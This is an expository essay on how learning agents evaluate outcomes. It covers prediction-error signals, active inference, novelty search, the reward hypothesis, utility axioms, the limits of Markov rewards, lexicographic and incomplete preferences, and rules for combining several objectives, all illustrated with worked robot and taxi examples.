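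Animals also learn to predict things that are neither good nor bad for them. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which rats learned associations between neutral cues before the researchers introduced any reward. Dopamine release in two regions of the striatum correlated with errors in predicting these cues, and later with errors in predicting reward. If dopamine guides both kinds of learning, as this suggests, then at least one internal teaching signal covers more than reward. A prediction-error signal still works like a critic, but it scores predictions by their accuracy rather than by their benefit to the animal.

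### Active inference and the return of preferences

Some theorists hope to explain action in terms of prediction too, without reward. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, object that the usual account is close to a tautology. On that account, optimal behaviour maximises value, but value is defined as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. In their alternative, active inference, an agent has a model of the world that gives some observations a higher probability than others, and it acts so that it observes the more probable ones. The agent thus tries to keep its surprisal low. Surprisal is −ln P(o), the same formula as a language model's loss, where P(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation o.

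A language model can lower its loss only by changing its predictions, whereas an active inference agent can also change the world. Suppose an animal's model gives a high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees and a very low probability to 32 degrees. When the animal gets cold, the observation is surprising. Active inference can explain a move into the sun as a way to reduce that surprise, without including a reward for warmth.

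The explanation works only if the animal does not adjust its model to expect cold instead. A pure predictor that spent a week in the cold would come to expect it and would then have no reason to move. The animal's expectation of warmth therefore has to persist despite the evidence, and an expectation that does this and makes an agent change the world to fit it works like a preference.

Rewards can also be converted into expectations of this kind. If an observation has a reward r(o), let the agent's prior probability for it be

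P(o) = e^r(o) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then ln P(o) = r(o) − ln Z, so the least surprising observations are also the most rewarding ones. For the can-collecting robot, suppose that in each period it finds a can (+1), finds nothing (0) or runs its battery flat (−3). The corresponding probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. These are not forecasts, because cans may be scarce and the robot's battery may often run flat. They are the robot's rewards written as probabilities.

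Friston and colleagues say openly that prior beliefs can absorb the cost functions of the usual theory, and that they want to fit that theory into a larger one. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, specifies the best policy by a probability distribution over "desired states". *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* says that the agent's model must be biased towards favourable observations, and *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* calls prior preferences goals.

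The theory does add something to a simple reward account. When an active inference agent compares plans, it favours those with a low expected free energy, G. In words, the formula that *Natural language syntax complies with the free-energy principle* gives for this quantity is

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of ln P(o)).

The first term makes the agent curious, and the second represents its preferences. Miller and colleagues describe a simulated maze in which the reward may be in the left or right arm and a cue at the bottom shows which. An agent that guesses will fail half the time. The active inference agent visits the cue first. After about 20 trials, once it is confident that the reward stays in one place, it goes there directly.

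Active inference therefore has a performance standard, in the form of prior preferences, but no separate reward signal. Its agents also have something like a critic, since they score possible plans by how well the plans fit these preferences. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* treats expected free energy as one of several functions that can motivate an agent, each of which assigns values to the agent's possible actions.

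Friston and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by tracing the preferences to slower processes that adjust them, such as learning over a lifetime and, ultimately, natural selection. This is a reasonable answer, but it is also available in reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues' definition of the best reward function explains an agent's standard by a slower process that selects for fitness. The question of what produced an agent's standard therefore applies to both rewards and expectations.

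### Searching for novelty without an objective

Sometimes an explicit objective makes a task harder. To escape a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull, you first have to push your fingers further in. A learner that scored each movement by how far it freed the fingers would keep pulling. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call problems of this kind deceptive, because the score points the search in the wrong direction. They argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to write a score that rewards the steps toward it.

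Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It is an evolutionary method that keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and favours new ones that differ from them. As *NOVELEAT*, a student project based on the method, sets out, the novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

For robots in a maze, the distance can be that between the places where they finish. If a robot's three nearest predecessors finished 1, 2 and 3 metres away, its score is 2. A robot that finishes in an unexplored corner, with its nearest predecessors 5, 6 and 7 metres away, scores 6, even if that corner is further from the exit.

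In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search reached the end of a deceptive maze in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded progress towards it, and produced two-legged walkers that went further. Lehman and Stanley suggest that because there are only so many simple ways to behave, a search for new behaviour eventually has to try more complicated ones. They do not claim that it always works, and in a large enough space of behaviours it could presumably keep finding useless new ones for a very long time.

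Novelty search does not use the task's objective as a guide, but it still has a critic because it scores every candidate. The choice of distance measure also affects what the search can discover. If the researcher compares only where robots end up, a robot that finds a quicker route to a familiar place does not count as new. Someone also still needs the original objective to recognise a solution. The experiments show that the standard people use to judge the outcome can be a poor guide for the search and that the search can do better with a different one, but they do not show that it can work without any standard.

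### Motives that no reward produced

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009) that an agent can acquire motives simply because of how it is built. When the agent perceives something, a mechanism in it responds by creating a goal, which the agent then pursues without expecting any benefit. Evolution could have produced such mechanisms because they were useful to an animal's ancestors, even if the animal itself cannot detect their usefulness.

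For example, a toddler who sees a stack of blocks may want to add another. On the usual account, she wants to because she expects pleasure or because stacking has been rewarded before. On Sloman's account, the sight of the blocks may be enough to trigger the goal. While pursuing it, she can also learn how blocks balance, even if she isn't trying to. That learning may be why evolution favoured the mechanism.

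The toddler has an end of her own, so she has a value system in the strongest of the three senses, but no reward produced it. Reinforcement learning tends to join ends and rewards. She is less clearly an example of learning without evaluation, because her goal comes with a standard of success. The block either stays on the stack or falls off, and she probably uses that result to improve. She may also learn by checking her predictions about when the blocks will fall, but no score explains why she adopted the goal.

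A defender of reward could reply that completing the stack is itself rewarding. If this means that some signal in the toddler's brain strengthens the actions that led to success, it is a factual claim that researchers could test. If "rewarding" means only that she achieved something she wanted, the reply is true of every motive, so it doesn't explain any of them.

### Whether the claim is trivial

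The same danger applies to the claim that every learner serves a standard. Whatever a system does, an observer can invent a score that it maximises, for instance by giving 1 point for each thing it actually does and 0 for anything else. If such a score counts as a standard, the claim cannot be false, and an engineer can learn nothing from it about what to build.

Under a stricter version, a learner serves a standard if some fixed function of its settings rises, at least on average, whenever it learns. The settings are whatever learning changes, such as connection weights or the choice of a strategy. The function must not depend on the time or on how the learner reached its current settings.

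A rule that Erkki Oja published in 1982 meets this requirement without any critic. It describes a simplified neuron that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to produce an output, y. If x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights, the weights change by

Δw = ηy(x − yw),

where η is a small positive number. The first part, ηyx, strengthens a connection when its input and the output are active together. The second part, −ηy²w, stops the weights from growing without limit.

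Suppose the neuron has two sensors that take turns. Half the time the first reads 3 or −3 while the second reads 0, and half the time the second reads 1 or −1 while the first reads 0, with both signs equally common. If the weights start at (0.6, 0.8), the variance of the output, which measures how widely it varies, is

½ × 1.8² + ½ × 0.8² = 1.94.

The average change in the weights is then η × (1.54, −1.15), so the neuron gives more weight to the first sensor and less to the second. The weights end up close to (1, 0), where the variance is 4.5, the highest possible for weights of that length. For small steps, the average change provably never lowers the variance divided by the squared length of the weights, so the neuron behaves as if it were maximising this ratio.

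Yet nothing in the neuron calculates the variance or compares it with anything. Each weight change depends only on the current inputs, output and weights. The rule also does not make high variance good for anyone. If the first sensor picks up electrical interference and the second a faint signal that an engineer wants to record, the neuron will follow its rule correctly and learn to respond to the interference, which makes it worse by the engineer's standard.

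Other learners fail the stricter test. For example, two programs might play rock, paper, scissors against each other, each switching to whatever would have beaten the other's last move. If both start with rock, they cycle through paper, scissors and rock indefinitely. No function could rise at every step, because it would have to rank paper above rock, scissors above paper and rock above scissors. Similarly, Lehman and Stanley note that when researchers evolve competing populations against one another, the populations sometimes cycle through the same behaviours without further progress.

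One could object that such a pair of programs is not learning because it does not improve. But if learning requires improvement, every learner serves a standard by definition. If learning only requires a system to change how it acts in response to earlier results, the pair does learn, and the claim that every learner serves a standard is false. The stricter version of the claim is therefore not trivial, since it rules out some systems that change with experience.

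The two examples also show that having a critic and serving a standard are different things. Each game-playing program has a rudimentary critic, which works out what would have beaten the opponent's last move, but the pair as a whole serves no fixed standard, whereas Oja's neuron serves one without having a critic. This difference affects how an engineer can change what a system learns. In a program that learns from reward, the engineer can change the reward and keep the learning rule. Oja's neuron has no reward, so the engineer would have to filter its inputs or replace the rule to make it favour the faint signal.

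## Whether one number can carry the whole assessment

Anyone who writes a reward for the can-collecting robot has to decide how many collected cans would offset a flat battery. Jones's vector of values would keep the assessments of cans and battery separate. The dispute is about whether the performance standard and the critic's evaluations should take the form of a single number or a vector. It arises whether the goals belong to the agent or to its designer.

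### The case for a single number

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal, the reward, which is a scalar rather than a vector. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why the idea matters to computer scientists. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, and all goals are rewards to be maximised, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

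Sutton also co-wrote a bolder proposal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception and learning, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel might maximise its survival time, for example, and a kitchen robot its owner's healthy eating. The paper accepts that an agent can have several objectives, but argues that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them, as well as different attitudes to risk.

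Another argument for using a single number is that an agent has to choose what to do. A robot with a low battery and a can in view cannot go to the charger and the can at once, so it has to weigh one against the other. Using a single number need not make the robot pursue only one goal. Suppose it has eight hours, and its score is the square root of the hours it spends on cans plus the square root of the hours it spends on bottles. It scores about 2.8 if it spends all eight hours on cans, but 4 if it spends four hours on each, so it divides its time.

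This argument shows that an agent needs a way to choose, but that doesn't require a common scale. A robot could recharge whenever its battery falls below 20 per cent and otherwise collect cans. This rule would always select an action without comparing the value of charge with the value of cans. Whether a single number could still describe the robot's choices depends on their pattern.

### The axioms behind a utility function

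In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns of preference a single number can describe. Their theorem has four axioms and concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A taxi's route is a lottery, for example, because it may lead to a quick journey, a slow one or a breakdown.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
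- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the alternative is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

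The utilities come from the preferences. Suppose a passenger would most like to arrive in 20 minutes, would accept 40, and would least like not to arrive at all. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0. By continuity, some gamble between these two is as good to her as a certain 40-minute journey. If that gamble has a 0.9 chance of the 20-minute journey and a 0.1 chance of not arriving, the 40-minute journey has a utility of 0.9. Independence lets the gamble replace the 40-minute journey wherever it occurs, so any route is equivalent to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. A route that takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability has a utility of 0.95. She should therefore prefer a route with a 0.96 chance of taking 20 minutes, even though it has a 0.04 chance of not getting her there.

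The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility and adding 3 would leave all her preferences unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards and utilities to sentences, and the preferences they represent to the sentences' meanings. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two utility functions mean the same thing if they rank everything in the same order.

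The theorem sets no limit on how many considerations lie behind the preferences. The passenger may care about speed, comfort, cost and the driver's conversation. If her choices satisfy the axioms, a single number will still describe them, whether or not she has that number in mind.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the axioms are requirements on goals rather than behaviour, so a person can have a goal that satisfies them and still pursue it badly.

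### What a sum of rewards adds

The utility function in the theorem scores whole outcomes, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score at each step. If the outcomes are histories of everything the agent has observed and done, the four axioms are enough to define that score. The reward for a step can be the utility of the history that includes the step minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the right total, but calculating them may require remembering the whole history.

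Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. Programs also commonly discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have a Markov reward of this kind if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In their version, γ may vary with the event that causes the delay. The utility of a history then has the form

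u(event, then future) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(future).

Under the fifth axiom, putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ. Suppose one future is worth 10 and another 6, and the robot first has to recharge, which has a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.9. The two futures are then worth 8 and 4.4, so the difference between them shrinks from 4 to 3.6. Their order stays the same unless γ is 0, in which case nothing after the event matters.

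Bowling and colleagues can state this condition without measuring how strong a preference is. If γ is 1, the agent must be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives it either "recharge, then A" or B, and the other gives it either "recharge, then B" or A. Both tosses give it an even chance of having to recharge and an even chance of each future, and they differ only in which future the recharging delays. The axiom therefore excludes goals for which the best next action depends on something the reward does not record.

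### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Such goals are easy to find. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who uses rewards to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. Alice can define the task by listing the policies she would accept. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every other policy. Abel and colleagues proved that some combinations of task and environment have no such Markov reward. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, but any direction will do, and the state consists only of its position.

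A round track with two stations shows why. At each station the robot can leave clockwise or anticlockwise, and either way it arrives at the other station. The rewards for these moves are a and b at the first station and c and d at the second.

| Direction from first station | Direction from second station | Reward for two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | Clockwise | a + c |
| Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise | b + d |
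| Clockwise | Anticlockwise | a + d |
| Anticlockwise | Clockwise | b + c |

Alice accepts the first two policies and rejects the other two. The rewards of the two accepted policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards of the two rejected ones. So no choice of the four numbers lets both accepted policies earn more than both rejected ones. Discounting does not help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

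This is a case against rewards that don't depend on past moves, more than against scalar rewards. If the state also records the robot's last direction, Alice can give a reward of 1 for repeating it and 0 for changing it, and one number is enough. Bowling and colleagues trace a closely related example to the fifth axiom. A clockwise move ranks above an anticlockwise one if the last move was clockwise, but below it if the last move was anticlockwise, so the ranking of the same future depends on what came before it.

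Abel and colleagues also tested how common it is for a task to have no Markov reward that expresses it. For each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward, and the share that had one decreased as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient procedure that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports if there is none.

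Alice has to know the environment to choose a suitable reward, because a task may have one in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. In a building she knows, Alice can list the places with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them, but the list will be wrong in another building. An ordinary reward responds only to what the robot does, and this instruction is about what it could do.

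### Weighted sums and several objectives

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligent agents usually have conflicting objectives, and that combining these into a weighted sum rules out some good compromises. Suppose three routes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. If the two weights add to 1, the better of the extreme routes always scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4. No choice of weights selects the compromise, although a passenger who dislikes both slow and uncomfortable journeys might well prefer it.

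An agent can choose the third route by maximizing a scalar that is not a weighted sum. If each route's utility is the lower of its two scores, the routes are worth 0, 0 and 4. The example therefore counts against Silver and colleagues' suggestion of weighted combinations, but not against using a single number.

The difficulty becomes more serious when reward accumulates over time. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can rank all of an agent's policies in the same order as an objective combining several rewards only if that objective ranks them by a weighted sum of the rewards' expected totals. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot represent the objectives of raising the lowest total, maximising the number of totals that reach a threshold, maximising one total subject to a minimum for another, or giving one total strict priority.

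These results depend on requiring the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate also show that for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. They think this is too weak a test, because a learning program in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies it might learn instead. Their earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, makes a less qualified claim, but its proofs also concern scalar Markov rewards, a restriction that is not part of Sutton's hypothesis.

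Skalse and Abate describe a risk-averse person who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. This preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.2 and the gamble an expected utility of 1.7. But a Markov reward cannot in general produce the same risk aversion in an agent that collects its reward gradually, because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected. As with the direction of travel, the remedy is to record the missing information. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues in which adding a running stock to the agent's information allows for goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

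### Preferences that violate independence

More memory does not help with a goal that violates independence. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes this point about goals that limit an expected amount. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise fares while keeping the expected chance of an accident at or below 2 per cent. Route A brings in 10 with a risk of 1 per cent, and route B brings in 20 with a risk of 3 per cent. The company prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives at all. Route A then has an expected fare of 5 and a risk of 0.5 per cent, while route B has an expected fare of 10 and a risk of 1.5 per cent. Both routes are now within the limit, so the company prefers B.

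The coin toss changes neither route, yet it reverses the company's preference between them, and no utility function can reproduce that reversal. The company also becomes inconsistent over time. Before the toss it plans to take B, but if the result is that the taxi drives, B's risk is 3 per cent and the company wants A. If the limit applies to each journey, this inconsistency is a good reason to call the preference irrational. A regulator who limits the average accident rate of a large fleet cares about the record of the whole fleet. That regulator might defend the preference because parked taxis lower the average, but a utility function over whole-fleet records need not violate the axiom.

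*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the Allais paradox, a well-known challenge to independence, among the limits of the reward hypothesis. In the usual version, people first choose between a certain million dollars and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, and many take the chance of five million. Independence rules out this combination because, in each choice, 89 per cent of the probability leads to the same result under both options (a million in the first choice, nothing in the second) and so should not affect their preference.

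Someone who chooses this way could say that winning nothing is worse after turning down a guaranteed million. If "nothing, with regret" counts as a separate outcome, the choices no longer violate the axiom. But if a theorist may always redescribe the outcomes, no example can count against the axiom, and saying that a number describes the agent's goals becomes as empty as saying that every system maximises the score for doing what it does.

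### When one consideration always comes first

Some people would say that safety should never give way to profit, however large the profit. This is a lexicographic preference, named after the way dictionaries order words by their first letters and use the second letters only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents such a preference when both considerations vary continuously.

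To prove this, let x be an option's safety and y its profit, each any number from 0 to 1, and suppose that some function u ranks the options correctly. For each level of safety x, the most profitable option must score higher than the least profitable, so there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). A safer option always scores higher, so the gaps for different levels of safety cannot overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of safety has a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

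If the options are few and their outcomes certain, a designer can put safety ahead of profit in a single score by giving safety a large weight. If safety comes in whole points and profit ranges from 0 to 100, then 1,000 times the safety score plus the profit ranks the options by safety first and profit second. The method fails once the designer has to compare probabilities. A self-driving taxi that loses a million points for a crash will still accept an extra crash risk of 1 in 200,000 to gain 10 points in fares, since the added risk lowers its expected score by only 5. A larger penalty reduces the extra risk the taxi will accept for that fare, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

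The continuity axiom fails here. If any chance of a crash makes a journey worse than every safe one, no gamble between a high fare and a crash is exactly as good as a low fare. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility function, but its values are vectors that the agent compares lexicographically. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extended his result to decisions over time and showed that two numbers are enough when there is one infinitely bad outcome and continuity holds among the safe ones. A crash scores (−1, 0), and a safe journey with ordinary utility u scores (0, u). A journey with a fare of 20 and a 1 per cent chance of a crash therefore scores (−0.01, 19.8), which is worse than staying in the garage at (0, 0).

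These agents still satisfy independence, so they avoid the taxi company's inconsistency. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if later rewards are discounted, a lexicographic agent in a finite environment always has a policy without randomness that is best from every starting point. An agent that maximises one total subject to a limit on another may have to randomise, and its best policy may depend on where it starts.

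Lexicographic preferences are complete and transitive, so they are hard to call irrational, but they may be impractical. If driving always carries some risk of a crash and staying in the garage carries none, the taxi never leaves the garage. If every route has a slightly different risk, fares never affect its choice of route. Most people who say that safety comes first still take the risk of driving to the shops. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives which allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

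### When neither option is better

Completeness requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them, so it can't leave any pair unranked. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. Some philosophers hold that certain values, such as justice and mercy, are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A designer who writes a scalar reward rules this out, whether or not they have thought about it.

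The economist Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of people, and developed a utility theory without it. Under suitable versions of the other axioms, a utility function still exists. If the agent prefers A to B, then A has the higher utility, but A can also have the higher utility when the agent has no preference between them. An agent that maximises such a function never picks an option when it prefers another available one, so a single number can still guide its choices. But that number does not fully describe its preferences, because it ranks some pairs of options that the agent does not.

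The usual argument that such gaps are irrational is the money pump, which works best against circular preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the original drink and three pennies less. To apply the argument to incomplete preferences, suppose a woman has a concert ticket that includes a free drink. She has no preference between this and a football ticket, so she agrees to swap. She also has no preference between the football ticket and a concert ticket without the drink, and she swaps again. She now has a ticket she likes less than the one she started with.

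Defenders of incomplete preferences answer that her preferences allowed the second swap but did not require it. If she follows a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up, she keeps the football ticket. The argument therefore shows that an agent with incomplete preferences needs a policy for a series of choices, not that it must fill the gaps in its preferences.

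A drawback of the rule is that the woman has to remember what she gave up. Someone with the same preferences who had never owned the ticket with the drink could accept the plain concert ticket. An observer who saw only the woman's refusal might conclude that she prefers football. Over such a series, her choices may come to look like those of someone with complete preferences, which makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone which axioms an agent's preferences satisfy.

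### Separate components as an aid to learning

Silver's and Vamplew's groups are partly answering different questions. If an agent's choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, one number can describe them, however many assessments went into them, and Silver and colleagues are right to that extent. Bowling and colleagues note that Markov rewards with several components can express more goals than scalar ones, but the additional goals violate at least one of their five axioms. An agent may still have good reasons to keep its assessments separate, even when one number can describe all its choices.

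Vamplew and colleagues argue that keeping the components of reward separate helps an agent adapt when its goals change. The robot in the earlier example can get 10 cans and 2 bottles from one routine, or 1 can and 50 bottles from another. While its owner wants only cans, a robot that learns from a scalar reward records the values 10 and 1. If the owner then decides to collect bottles, these values are useless and the robot has to try both routines again. A robot that has recorded (10, 2) and (1, 50) can apply the new weights and switch at once. But it must have counted bottles before anyone wanted them, so the designer has to guess what might matter later.

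Vamplew and colleagues also argue, contrary to Silver and colleagues, that vector rewards are more general than scalar ones. A scalar is a vector with one component, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but not the reverse. The added generality can have a drawback in games. A game with a finite number of players and moves, and one score per player, always has an equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly random, from which no player gains by departing alone. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an equilibrium may not exist when each player has several scores. They also concede that an agent could acquire knowledge, learn by imitation and develop a language from a scalar reward, though they doubt that its language would be as complex as human speech.

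Vamplew and colleagues draw part of their evidence from biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait. Even an appetite for salt involves several signals, from the taste receptors, the gut and the concentration of the blood. They conclude that such objectives cannot be reduced to a single one. This goes further than the evidence, because a number that depends on the state of the body can give priority to pain now and to hunger later. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* criticizes the reward hypothesis but accepts that having many drives does not refute it. The same paper cites a finding that individual dopamine neurons signal different prediction errors for different features instead of all broadcasting one number.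 If so, brains may learn from something more like a vector, even if a single utility function could describe the animal's choices.

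## How an agent can decide with several assessments

An agent that keeps its assessments separate still needs a way to decide when they disagree. Jones met this problem with Asa H lite, a program that learns patterns from what it observes. The program records how long each pattern lasts and how often it has occurred, and rates the pattern by multiplying the two. In the blog post *Value pluralism again* (2011), Jones asked whether duration and frequency deserve equal weight, and whether to keep them as a vector instead of combining them. These questions concern the performance standard and the critic that applies it, and would arise even if the program had no ends of its own.

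Suppose pattern A lasts 10 seconds and has occurred 3 times, B lasts 4 seconds and has occurred 8 times, and C lasts 9 seconds and has occurred 3 times. Multiplying length by occurrences gives 30, 32 and 27, so the program rates B highest. Under Jones's alternative, Pareto dominance, one pattern is better than another only if it is higher on at least one measure and no lower on the other. A beats C because it is longer and equally frequent, but B is not ranked against either.

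Multiplying a pattern's duration by its number of occurrences gives the total time it has occupied. If the program is supposed to account for as much of its experience as possible, B is better, with 32 seconds to A's 30. If it is supposed to predict far ahead, recognising A is more useful, because A lasts ten seconds and B only four. A designer who cared more about duration could square it before multiplying, and A would then score 300 to B's 128.

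One advantage of multiplying over adding is that the choice of units doesn't affect the ranking. If the program measured duration in minutes instead of seconds, every product would shrink by the same factor. With a sum, A beats B by 13 to 12 in seconds, but B wins by about 8.1 to 3.2 in minutes. So a designer who adds two quantities without explicit weights still weights them by choosing the units.

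How complete a ranking the program needs depends on what it does with the patterns. If it can store two, it can drop C and keep A and B without deciding which is better. If it can store only one, it has to choose between A and B, and dominance does not settle that choice. Dominance settles fewer comparisons as the number of components grows. If the components are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two patterns dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two components, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten.

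### Rules that finish the ranking

Some rules for choosing between unranked options are scalarisations, which turn each option's vector of scores into a single number. Others compare the components one at a time. Different rules can lead to different choices among the taxi routes P, Q and R, which scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for speed and comfort.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
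| Weighted sum, with 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for comfort | 6 | 4 | 4 | P |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 0 | Q |
| Comfort of at least 3, then the highest speed | Fails | 4 | 0 | Q |
| Speed first, with comfort to break ties | 10 | 4 | 0 | P |
| Worst component | 0 | 4 | 0 | Q |

No weighted sum can pick Q with these scores, but if Q scored (6, 6), equal weights would choose it by 6 to 5. A weighted sum trades speed for comfort at a fixed rate, so it misses a compromise only when the compromise gives up too much of both.

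Each of the other rules also has odd consequences. If comfort must reach a threshold of 3, a route that scores (1, 3) for speed and comfort beats one that scores (10, 2.9). If speed always comes first, a tiny gain in speed outweighs any loss of comfort. An agent that maximises the worst component ignores everything else, so it prefers (4, 4) to (100, 3.9). Its choice also depends on the units. Between (6, 3) and (4, 4) it chooses the second, but if the designer doubles the comfort scale, the scores become (6, 6) and (4, 8) and it chooses the first.

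Maximising the worst component can also stop an agent from acting at all. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) considers an agent that compares each action with doing nothing, which scores 0 on every component. With dozens of components, almost any action will make at least one slightly worse, so the agent will usually do nothing. For example, if an action has an independent 10 per cent chance of lowering each of 20 components, the chance that it lowers none of them is only about 12 per cent.

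Smith and colleagues therefore propose softer rules that penalise losses heavily but not without limit. In the one that did best in their tests, the agent transforms each component x and then adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Under this rule, a gain of 3 on one objective does not make up for a loss of 1 on another, since the total is 1.39 − 1.72 = −0.33, which is worse than doing nothing. A gain of 6 does, with a total of 0.23. But even a gain of 20 does not make up for a loss of 3, because the total is about −16.

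They compared several such rules with an existing threshold method in four small grid worlds. In each, the agent received one reward for completing a task and another that penalised side effects. In one world, the agent could reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open behind it, in 8 by closing them, or in 10 by going around, and the designers wanted it to take the 8-move route. They also repeated the tests with one of the rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, to see how much each rule depended on the rewards' scales. They report that the rule above learned faster than the threshold method. The rule is still a scalarisation, meaning that it combines the rewards into a single number, but unlike the threshold method, it does not require the designer to specify in advance exactly how much safety is enough.

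### Before or after averaging

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer also has to decide whether to apply the rule before or after averaging over them. Suppose the passenger tosses a coin and takes P if it lands heads and R if it lands tails. The average result is (5, 5), which dominates Q. If she averages first and then takes the worst component, the coin toss scores 5 and Q scores 4. If she takes the worst component of each possible journey first, the toss scores 0 whichever way it lands, so Q scores higher.

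The order makes no difference with a weighted sum, because the weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums. With other rules, the order can reverse the decision. Averaging first makes sense for a commuter who travels every day and wants a year that is reasonably quick and comfortable overall. She could alternate between P and R instead of tossing a coin. Averaging first makes much less sense for a patient who will make the journey once and could not bear either extreme.

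Averaging first can also make an agent inconsistent over time. If the coin lands heads, the passenger faces P for certain. P's worst component is 0, so another toss again looks better. If she keeps applying the rule only to the future, she will toss the coin forever. She can avoid this by treating the toss as settled or by keeping a record of her past journeys. The taxi company with a limit on its expected accident rate had a similar problem, because its preferences, like hers, violate the independence axiom.

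The difference can be enormous when the rule penalises losses exponentially, as the one tested by Smith and colleagues does. A 10 per cent chance of losing 50 has an average loss of 5, and f(−5) is about −147. If the agent instead transforms each possible outcome before averaging, the result is about −5 × 10²⁰, which no realistic gain could offset. Smith and colleagues applied their function to the agent's learned estimates of future reward, which already average over chance, so their agents were much more tolerant of rare disasters than one would expect from the formula alone.

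### Leaving the choice to chance

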